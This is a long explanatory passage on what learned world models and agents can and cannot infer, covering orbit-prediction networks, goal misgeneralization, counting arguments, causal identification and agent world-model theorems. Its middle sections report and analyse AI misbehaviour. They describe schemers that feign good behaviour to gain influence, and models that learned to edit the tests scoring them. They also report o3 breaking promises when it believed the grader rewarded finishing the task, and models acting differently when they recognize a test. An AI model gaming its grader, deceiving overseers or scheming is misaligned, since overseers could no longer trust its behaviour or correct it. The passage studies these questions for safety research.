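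Using exact coordinates instead of bins removes both problems, but Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network uses each forecast as an input for the next, so small errors grow, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. It then forecast the second 50 points of an orbit from the first 50 more accurately than the best network with bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

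### Ellipses from a long history, forces from a short one

With these changes, the network predicted well but still didn't represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the network's context length, the number of past positions it can use. They looked for weighted sums of its internal activity that matched either the force or the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
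|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, and they found a gradual change from one to the other at context lengths in between. The networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts.

Limiting the network to two positions does supply part of the answer. For a short time step h,

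next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration.

A network that can use only the two positions has to calculate the last term correctly. Rearranging the equation shows that the acceleration is a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. In these data the force depends only on the acceleration, so researchers could recover the force from almost any accurate network with this context.

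The researchers built in the assumption that a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity. That assumption doesn't specify the inverse-square law. The network learned from the data how the pull varies with distance, and if springs had held the planets, it could have learned a pull that grows with distance.

That assumption works only because every star in their data had the same mass. Masses varied tenfold in the data of Vafa and colleagues. Two positions can't show whether a star is heavy or light, so a network limited to two would forecast badly on that data. Choosing two also required knowing what kind of law to look for. Someone who wanted only the best forecasts would have chosen the longer context and ended up with the Keplerian network.

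Being able to read the force from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model of a pole balancing on a cart. The model represented the current state exactly but used a faulty rule to calculate the next one. The readouts stayed perfect however bad the rule became.

### Did fine-tuning damage the network?

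Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the original result to the test. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its internal activity to predict the force. On orbits unlike those in the network's training data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network's own computation accounted for part of the 0.91.

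They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and they think training on such narrow data erased what the network had learned. In a separate test on simulated supernovas, a network that had never learned to predict the explosions still gave fairly good estimates of energy after fine-tuning, so testing a network by fine-tuning it can also make it look better than it is.

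This is a serious objection to concluding from the force test that the network had no information about force. It is weaker against the claim that the network didn't use Newton's law, because a readout can't show which information a network relies on. Their own formula also differs from Newton's law, because it adds an unexplained term to 1/r² instead of multiplying 1/r² by the masses.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the fine-tuning step but changed the training before it. They scored the direction of the predicted forces from −1 to 1, where 1 means exactly right. A network much like Vafa's scored 0.34. Another scored 0.54 after training on positions relative to the star, with an extra objective that linked changes in its internal activity to the planet's movement. Its training included no forces before fine-tuning. So fine-tuning doesn't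 always ruin the result, though the improvement comes from a single training run of each network.

### False physics or no physics?

If the first network had learned Kepler's ellipses, its belief would have been true of its data, because the simulated planets follow ellipses. The belief would be false only for a planet that something else was also pulling on. The results don't show that the network had learned even the ellipses. The force can be estimated from information in the network, but a little further training didn't make the network apply a single law. It is therefore better described as lacking a unified theory than as believing a wrong one.

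More orbits of the same kind might have improved the model's map of space, but they wouldn't have favored computing forces over fitting ellipses, because both methods predict undisturbed orbits perfectly. The two methods would have made different predictions for planets that noticeably pull on each other.

More data can distinguish two force laws only if some of the recorded orbits would differ between them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. If the two are equally strong at a distance of 1, they produce the same circular orbit there, so no recording of that orbit can tell them apart. Stretched orbits can distinguish them, because gravity puts the star at a focus of the ellipse and the spring-like pull puts it at the center. Vafa's data included many stretched orbits, so they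 contained evidence against the spring-like pull.

An experimenter who had observed only the circular orbit could distinguish the two laws by releasing an object from rest at a distance of 2, where gravity would give it an acceleration of 1/4 and the spring would give it 2. In Yuan and Liu's example, the measurements are noisy enough that the experimenter would choose the wrong law about 25 percent of the time after one release and about 1.5 percent of the time after ten.

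## Goals that agree in training and differ afterwards

Two goals can earn an agent the same rewards throughout its training, just as gravity and a spring can hold a planet on the same circular orbit. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level.

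Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This agent still avoided pits on the new levels, but it used that skill to pursue the wrong goal. Rewarding it for reaching the end of the level would have been a mistake in specifying the reward, but the designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, as they intended, and every reward it received was correct.

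Saying that such an agent has a goal means only that it acts as if it had one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in language models. The right answer to every multiple-choice training question was A, so the models learned to choose answers by their position.

### Mazes with the cheese in the corner

Moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to prevent the problem in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried smaller shares in similar games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the wrong goal is to reach the corner. A maze with the cheese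 elsewhere is a distinguishing input because the two goals call for different routes.

Suppose the best possible score on every maze is 1, and let α (alpha) be the share of mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of those mazes and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best. If α is 0.001, the mouse averages at least 0.999 without ever looking for cheese. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average might therefore stop with this mouse. Inductive bias, which this calculation leaves out, might instead lead training to a better one.

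Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this kind of training with a method that selects levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − agent's score on the level.

One program searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally on every level, which would bring its highest regret down to zero. If training brings it within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε even on rare levels, a standard that a mouse that ignores the cheese can't meet.

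Selecting levels by regret finds the rare ones that distinguish the two goals, even if nobody knows what the wrong goal is. Suppose there are 100,000 mazes and the cheese is away from the corner in 100 of them. At first the mouse does badly everywhere, but once it has learned to run to the corner, its regret is close to 0 on 99,900 mazes and close to 1 on the other 100. A program that looks for high regret will collect those 100. If half of the mouse's practice then comes from them, it meets them 500 times as often as it would if mazes were chosen at random. Selecting by low scores would work less well, because it would also collect mazes with no route to the cheese. The mouse always scores zero on these, but its regret is also zero because no other mouse could do better.

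In the second game, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

They tried two ways of selecting levels by regret. One stores high-regret levels so the agent can practice on them again, and the other also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. The table compares ordinary training, which draws levels at random, with the editing method using best possible scores that a separate algorithm calculated exactly.

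| Distinguishing levels in training | Ordinary training | Editing method with exact regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong goal in all three games | Wrong goal, unless the edits can create distinguishing levels |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Often the wrong goal in all three | Intended goal in all three |
| 1% | Intended goal only in the dish game | Intended goal in all three |
| 10% | Mostly the intended goal in all three | Intended goal in all three |

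In practice, the best possible score is usually unknown. The programs were less reliable when they instead used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely score well by luck on a level with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and overlooked the levels that mattered.

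Developers therefore can't rely on more training to correct a wrong goal if no training level distinguishes it from the intended one. If a few levels do, ordinary training may correct it slowly, as with the café's rare days with fewer lids. In the dish game, training for much longer helped only slightly, while seeking out the distinguishing levels helped a lot. But this works only if developers can produce such levels and the reward is right on them too.

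### Which goal an agent learns when several fit

If the rewards don't favor either of two goals, the goal a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias and on what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects. An agent trained only on red crosses has had no feedback on whether to prefer a red ring or a blue cross.

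The agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young rated the objects much as chess players are rated, then tested the ratings on pairs they had set aside. In about 90 percent of these pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to choose the blue cross.

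Most of the agents then trained on a second goal. They continued to favor features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't include those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on red crosses and then on red rings valued rings less than if it had started with blue crosses. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

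### How training selects motives

A more capable AI may understand that it is in training, so a wider range of goals could lead it to behave well there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* analyzes such goals with the behavioral selection model, in which training selects motives through the behavior they cause. When an action earns high reward, training strengthens whatever inside the AI led to it, so motives that lead to such actions gain influence.

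A simplified calculation shows what this can and can't do. Suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by e raised to the power of the reward it earns. After n rounds,

odds of A against B = initial odds × e^(n × (average reward of A − average reward of B)).

If motive A gets a reward of 1 per round and motive B gets 0.99, 1,000 rounds multiply the odds in favor of A by about 22,000. The odds never change if both get the same reward.

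The model identifies three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself or something closely connected to it, such as being the AI that the developers deploy.
- A schemer wants something it could get later by having influence, such as a world full of paperclips, and behaves well in training to gain that influence.
- A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests when coding and pleasing the user in conversation, can add up to the same behavior.

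The motive the developers intended can also earn the highest reward, but only if the reward is right. Suppose 1 coding task in 100 has a faulty test that only a wrong answer can pass. An AI that tries to write correct code earns an average of 0.99, and one that tries only to pass the tests earns 1. On the simplified calculation, 1,000 tasks would shift the odds by a factor of 22,000 toward the AI that tries only to pass the tests.

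When training rewards several motives equally, which one emerges depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, which play the same role as inductive bias. Training may favor a single goal that applies to every task, because every task can reinforce it. This would favor fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of narrower motives. But a schemer also has to check whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes the AI's behavior, and the mechanism for it might fade. What the AI learned from human text before reinforcement learning could also matter, and might favor the intended motive.

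These motives could lead to very different behavior after training. Developers might reveal some of them by honestly offering an AI control of its own reward on an isolated computer. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. One that wants the developers to deploy it should decline, and so should a schemer that needs to stay in use. An AI that declines could therefore still be dangerous. Training AIs to decline may only teach them to distrust such offers, or may produce an AI that seeks influence instead of reward.

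The behavioral selection model also leaves out influences that may matter more. A capable AI might revise its goals by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other AIs after training.

### Are schemers likely because there are more of them?

The counting argument is an attempt to say which motives training will produce. Carlsmith, who examined it in a 2023 report on scheming, imagines an AI that developers reward for getting gold coins. The argument has four steps:

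1. To earn high reward without scheming, the AI needs a fairly specific goal, such as coins, something that nearly always comes with coins, or reward.
2. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else in the long run.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

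Step 2 depends on several assumptions. As Carlsmith notes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, the AI must have goals and understand its situation, a wide variety of goals must lead to scheming, and schemers must perform almost perfectly in training. The CoinRun agent could hardly scheme, since it didn't know it was being trained. Even an AI that does know this has reason to scheme only if it expects scheming to protect its goal. It would have no such reason if it thought further training would change its goal whatever it did.

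Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also doubt that an AI has distinct internal goals to count. They think its goals are only a way of summarizing its behavior, so it has no separate component that could represent paperclips as the goal instead of coins. But some people scheme, even though people may not have such a component either.

They object mainly to step 4, using a parallel argument. A network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems could give any answers to the other 99,999,008. Only one set of answers is entirely right, and the number of possible sets has more than 430 million digits. By the reasoning of step 4, the network should get almost all the new problems wrong. But networks can learn to add. Networks that fail on new examples exist, and researchers have deliberately produced some with weights close to those that ordinary training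 finds, but ordinary training usually avoids them.

So the number of possibilities shows nothing without a measure, which specifies how likely training is to reach each one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws a straight line at random from one point on a circle to another. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? There are at least three answers:

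- 1/3 if the person picks two random points on the circle and joins them.
- 1/2 if the person picks a random point along a radius and draws the line at right angles to it.
- 1/4 if the person picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the middle of the line.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Similarly, the probability that training produces a schemer depends on how training selects among networks.

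Defenders of the counting argument reply that they meant to count the programs or weight settings that produce each behavior, and never meant to count all behaviors equally. Simple behaviors can be produced by more programs or weight settings. If programs are 20 bits long, a rule that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs follow it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs follow it. This version of the argument can explain why networks learn to add, if addition is simpler than the wrong alternatives.

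A bad goal can be more likely than the intended one, but it doesn't have to be. If all 20-bit programs are equally likely and the intended goal takes 10 bits, the other 10 bits can vary, so 1,024 programs have that goal. A bad goal that takes 15 bits has 32 programs. A hundred such goals have 3,200 programs in total, so a bad goal is about three times as likely as the intended one. If there are only ten, they have 320 programs, and the intended goal is about three times as likely. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for a real AI.

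A critic in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal, even though a vast number of strange goals would also have fit those levels. This suggests that training favors a simple goal over a large number of complicated ones. A defender answered that an AI capable of scheming is different, because it would behave well in training whatever its long-term goal was. Moving the coin can rule out the goal "go to the end of the level" but not "behave well until it is safe to make paperclips".

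Another reply is that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable measure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares this to DNA. Of all the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet a selection process can easily make legs common. We don't know how hard it is to design training that does the same for friendly goals.

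Carlsmith isn't convinced by step 4 either. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, 100 training steps could overcome that ratio if each halved the possibilities. But training can reduce the proportion of schemers only if scheming affects how training treats a model. On the simplified calculation, a disadvantage of 0.01 per round would overcome the ratio in about 7,000 rounds, but with equal rewards the ratio would never change. Carlsmith thinks scheming might well have such a disadvantage, because it takes extra reasoning, and sees this as an important source of hope.

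Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version of the argument, which is that we should take scheming seriously because many goals could lead to it and we don't know which goals training favors. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose there are ten Chinese restaurants nearby and one Mexican one. If Bob chose a restaurant at random, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 percent. If he chose a cuisine at random first, the chance is 50 percent. Someone who thinks these two methods are equally likely should say about 70 percent, so the number of restaurants should affect the estimate, but by less than if Bob had certainly chosen among restaurants at random.

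Belrose and Pope reject this version too, and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith asked in reply what better method would give Chinese food a low probability. This is a good reply, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against it. To justify 0.1 percent, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training works against schemers. They offer some, such as that networks tend to learn functions in which small changes in input produce only small changes in output, while a schemer has to change its behavior completely in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. But some language models already behave differently when they recognize a test, so this tendency isn't strong enough to settle the question.

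### Evidence from a language model's training

Experiments can now test some of this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

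To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, so the models couldn't imitate AIs in them. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

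The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

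The late version also responded more to the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of the other three changed little.

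Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests that scored them. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the trained version.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but the evidence for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI has since surpassed. The tasks were mostly short, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The experiment also can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means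 to something else. A schemer that expected the grader to reward finishing the task might break its promise too, so the results don't settle the counting argument.

Højmark and colleagues think more varied training may fail to remove reward-seeking. In the mazes, selecting levels by regret worked because a mouse that ran to the corner lost reward whenever the cheese was elsewhere. A competent reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader loses no reward on any task, so its measured regret is always zero. If the grader makes a mistake, training favors the reward-seeker over a model that does what the developers wanted.

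## How interventions and varied data separate rival models

Højmark and colleagues could recognize reward-seeking models only by changing what the models believed about the grader. Causes, too, can often be identified only by changing something. Someone who only watches two things may never learn which causes the other, but may find out quickly by changing one of them.

### The dog and the cat

Suppose a woman looks into her yard 100 times and notes each time whether her dog is barking (X) and whether a neighbor's cat is on the fence (Y).

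| | Cat on the fence | Cat elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dog barking | 18 | 2 |
| Dog quiet | 32 | 48 |

The barking may drive the cat onto the fence, or the sight of the cat on the fence may set off the dog. More visits to the window won't settle this. The reason, as Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, point out, is that any joint distribution factors in both directions:

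P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

If barking is the cause, the dog barks 20 percent of the time, and the cat is on the fence 90 percent of the time when the dog barks and 40 percent when it doesn't. If the cat is the cause, it is on the fence half the time, and the dog barks 36 percent of the time when the cat is there and 4 percent when it isn't. Under both accounts, the two happen together 18 percent of the time, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5 × 0.36, and the other three combinations of barking and the cat's position also have the same probabilities. A hidden common cause could also produce these numbers. For example, passing trucks might set off the dog and frighten the cat.

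An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it and leaving everything else as it was. Researchers write do(X = 1) for setting X to 1. Suppose the woman can make the dog bark on command, keep it quiet with a biscuit, and lift the cat onto the fence or keep it off. The three accounts then make different predictions.

| | Barking moves the cat | The cat sets off the dog | Trucks cause both |
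|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on the fence if she makes the dog bark | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Cat on the fence if she keeps the dog quiet | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Dog barks if she puts the cat on the fence | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Dog barks if she keeps the cat off | 20% | 4% | 20% |

The command must not itself frighten the cat, or the woman would be changing two things at once.

A Markov equivalence class is a set of causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) that imply the same independencies among the variables, including those that hold only once some other variable is known. "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" belong to the same class because neither implies any independence. With three variables, observation alone can sometimes reveal the direction of the arrows. For example, a car needs both fuel and a charged battery to start. Among all cars, having fuel is unrelated to having a charged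 battery, but among cars that won't start, those with fuel are more likely to have a dead battery. If failing to start emptied tanks and drained batteries, fuel and charge would be related among all cars. So if there are no hidden causes, the observed pattern shows that fuel and charge affect whether the car starts, rather than the reverse.

Extra assumptions can also break the tie between two variables. For example, if the effect is a multiple of the cause plus random noise, and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, unlimited observations reveal the direction. Chalupka and colleagues try a different assumption, that nature draws the cause's probabilities and the effect's probabilities independently, with all values equally likely. If the two directions are equally probable to begin with, the odds that X is the cause are then

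P(Y) × (1 − P(Y)) / [P(X) × (1 − P(X))] = 0.25 / 0.16 = 1.6.

This slightly favors the barking. But even when the assumption is true, the method picks the wrong direction about 40 percent of the time for variables with two values, and less than 0.1 percent of the time for variables with ten. If the probabilities arise in some other way, the method could be wrong every time.

### What one intervention is worth

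Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, worked out how fast a Bayesian learner finds the right direction. They studied two variables where

effect = w × cause + noise,

and both the cause and the noise follow bell curves of unknown width. Suppose w is 1 and the cause and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the effect has a variance of 2. Reversing the arrow gives exactly the same joint distribution if the new cause has a variance of 2, w is ½ and the noise has a variance of ½.

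They prove that with observation alone, the posterior odds between the two directions settle at a constant that depends on the priors. Unlike the odds between the heavy coin and the faulty machine, which never moved, these odds can move at first, because each direction has its own prior over w and the variances, and the data determine which values matter. In one of their simulations, the odds settled in favor of the wrong direction. The learner can't correct for this because it doesn't know which way its priors are misleading it. If the two variables are unrelated, however, observation alone is enough to discover that.

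Adding interventions makes the probability of the wrong answers shrink exponentially, roughly as e^(−N × D), where N is the total number of samples. The rate D depends on how many of the samples are only observations. The table gives the rates for one set of values where the researchers intervened on the cause. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Share of samples that are observations | Rate D | Probability left on wrong answers after 50 samples |
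|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 3 in a trillion |
| 50% | 0.30 | 3 in 10 million |
| 90% | 0.07 | 3 in 100 |

If all samples took the same effort to collect, the learner in this example should mostly intervene. But observations often take almost no effort. Dividing D by the share of interventions gives the rate per intervention, which rises from about 0.59 in the first row to 0.70 in the last, so having nine observations for every intervention helps a little.

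Sometimes observations are essential. Suppose the cat makes the dog bark, but the woman experiments only on the dog. She finds that the cat ignores the barking, as it would if the two animals' behavior were unrelated. To learn that it is related, she also has to watch them without intervening. Lungu and colleagues prove that when researchers intervene on the effect, some mixture of observational and experimental data is always best. When they intervene on the cause, a mixture is best only if the link is moderately strong and they set the cause to a fairly ordinary value. These results cover only two variables with a linear relationship and no hidden common cause.

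### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, illustrate them as follows:

- Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- Doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Answers at the first level can be badly misleading at the second. In an example from Park and Lee, with one number filled in here, doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. None of the patients on A recover, and 37.5 percent of those on B do. Yet if the doctors gave everyone A, 40 percent would recover, compared with 30 percent if they gave everyone B. Treatment A looks useless because only the patients least likely to recover receive it.

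A network trained on this clinic's records would learn to predict recovery from the treatment a patient received. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026), such predictions can be taken as the effects of actions only if the actions in the data were random or the model includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

Experiments leave questions at the third level open. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't. The pill may do nothing. Or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. No trial can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both take the pill and not take it. Yet they differ about a woman who took the pill and recovered. She would have recovered anyway if the pill does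 nothing, but would have stayed ill without it if the second possibility is true.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalizes this. For almost every causal model, another model gives the same answers at a lower level of the hierarchy and different answers at a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that "almost every" means the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a single line drawn across a dartboard. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without assumptions, observations never settle every question about interventions. In special cases, such as a world where nothing happens by chance, interventions can settle every question about what would have happened otherwise.

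The theorem is about settling every question at a higher level, so data from a lower level may still settle some of them, especially with added assumptions. If the woman knows that her dog never looks at the fence, she can rule out one of her explanations without touching either animal.

### What a competent agent must have learned

So far the question has been what data a learner needs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a learner must know if it already copes well with interventions.

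A bet on the cat shows how their proof works. An agent that can't see the yard earns a point for guessing correctly whether the cat is on the fence. We tell it that someone will make the dog bark with probability p and will otherwise lock the cat indoors. If barking moves the cat, the cat will be on the fence with probability 0.9 × p, so the agent should guess "fence" when p is above 0.56. If barking has no effect on the cat, the probability is 0.5 × p, so guessing "fence" is never the better choice. We can therefore tell which way the arrow points from the guesses of an agent that guesses well for every p. An agent with the arrow backward would guess badly whenever p was between 0.56 and 1.

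Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all such mixtures of interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its score. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, we can still recover an approximate model from them, though it may lack some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions.

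The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, as a bet on the cat doesn't affect the cat. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like, and the agent must decide well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The theorem doesn't cover a few finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies, and only the average matters to the agent, we can't learn about that variable from the agent's choices.

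The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. An agent that has only watched the yard could have the arrow's direction correct because of its inductive bias, but it wouldn't have learned the direction from the data.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. We ask it to push 100 times and to commit beforehand to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A robot that chooses well picks "more than k" when k is 69 or less and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. We can infer the 70 percent from the value of k at which its choice switches, without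 seeing the door.

If n is the number of steps in the goals, P is the true probability of a result, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

For the door and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds only half as often. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

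This proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends the result to agents that perform well only on average or that act partly at random. The paper also shows that agents that see only part of the state must remember the information they need to predict the outcomes they are tested on.

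A competent agent can still hold several kinds of false belief:

- It may be wrong about rare events. If a result has a probability of 0.001, the bound above for a perfect agent is 0.0045, so the agent could treat the result as impossible.
- An agent that cares only about the next step may need no model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of some such agents reveal nothing about the probabilities, even though the agents always choose correctly.
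- It may be wrong about which of two simultaneous things causes the other. If the state records the dog and the cat at the same moment, an agent can reach every goal by predicting the next state, whichever way the arrow points. It would need the right arrow only if someone changed how the yard works.
- It may be wrong at Pearl's third level. Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of what each action would do doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

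The results also show only that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, not how the agent uses that information or whether it represents the model in any recognizable form. They apply only to situations the tests cover. Nayebi observes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish between states that its goals never test.

### One robot arm, sampled in two ways

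Better data don't always require new variables or a new kind of experiment. It may be enough to sample the same system more widely.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. The network turns each observation into a list of numbers. Training pulls the lists for related observations together while keeping all the lists spread out in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. They prove that the best network recovers the hidden variables behind the observations exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection, if those variables are independent, follow bell curves, and drift in a simple random way. In a broad class of worlds with independent hidden variables, the bell curve is the only distribution for which this holds.

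They tested this with images of a simulated arm with two joints, whose angles fully describe its state. When they drew the angles at random from a bell curve, weighted sums of the true angles accounted for up to 95 percent of the variation in the network's numbers (an R² of 0.95). When they instead trained networks on images of the same arm as a control program moved it toward targets, the figure never rose above 50 percent.

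The second group of networks still encoded some information about the arm's angles. At the best spacing between frames, a weighted sum of the network's numbers recovered each angle with an R² of about 0.8. With consecutive frames, it recovered one angle with an R² of 0.71 and could not recover the other. The first group was also better for planning. A straight line between two of its lists of numbers corresponded to a nearly direct movement of the arm, while straight lines in the second group corresponded to detours.

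A program that heads for its target visits only some of the positions it could reach, like a reward-seeking learner that stops exploring. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting training data by something close to a random walk. But the experiment doesn't isolate coverage as the cause, because the targeted movements also broke other assumptions of the theorem. The two joints moved at different speeds, and the angles sometimes wrapped around. In a separate test, recovery was best when the hidden variables followed a bell curve and worse when they were spread evenly, so covering every state equally isn't ideal either.

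### Identification before complexity

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that researchers who want AI to find mechanisms should worry less about how powerful their models are and more about whether their data could reveal the mechanism. He uses "identifying structure" to mean stated assumptions about the mechanism and how it produces the measurements, together with data that would look different if a rival mechanism were true.

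The theory that bad air, or miasma, causes disease is a warning example. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning the streets did improve health. But filth also spreads germs, so germ theory predicted the same observations. More reports of smelly neighborhoods couldn't show which theory was right, but comparing households with different water sources could, as could growing microbes in the laboratory.

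McCormick's example of success is Gregor Mendel's work on pea plants. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, about 9 in 16 of the offspring (56 percent) had round yellow peas. He explained this by proposing that each parent passes on one of its two factors for shape and one of its two for color. McCormick compares this with a deliberately silly rule that flips two weighted coins for each offspring, one for shape and one for color, and gives exactly the same proportions. But if the hybrids are crossed with plants that have wrinkled green peas, Mendel's rule predicts round yellow peas in 25 percent of the offspring, while the coin rule still predicts 56 percent.

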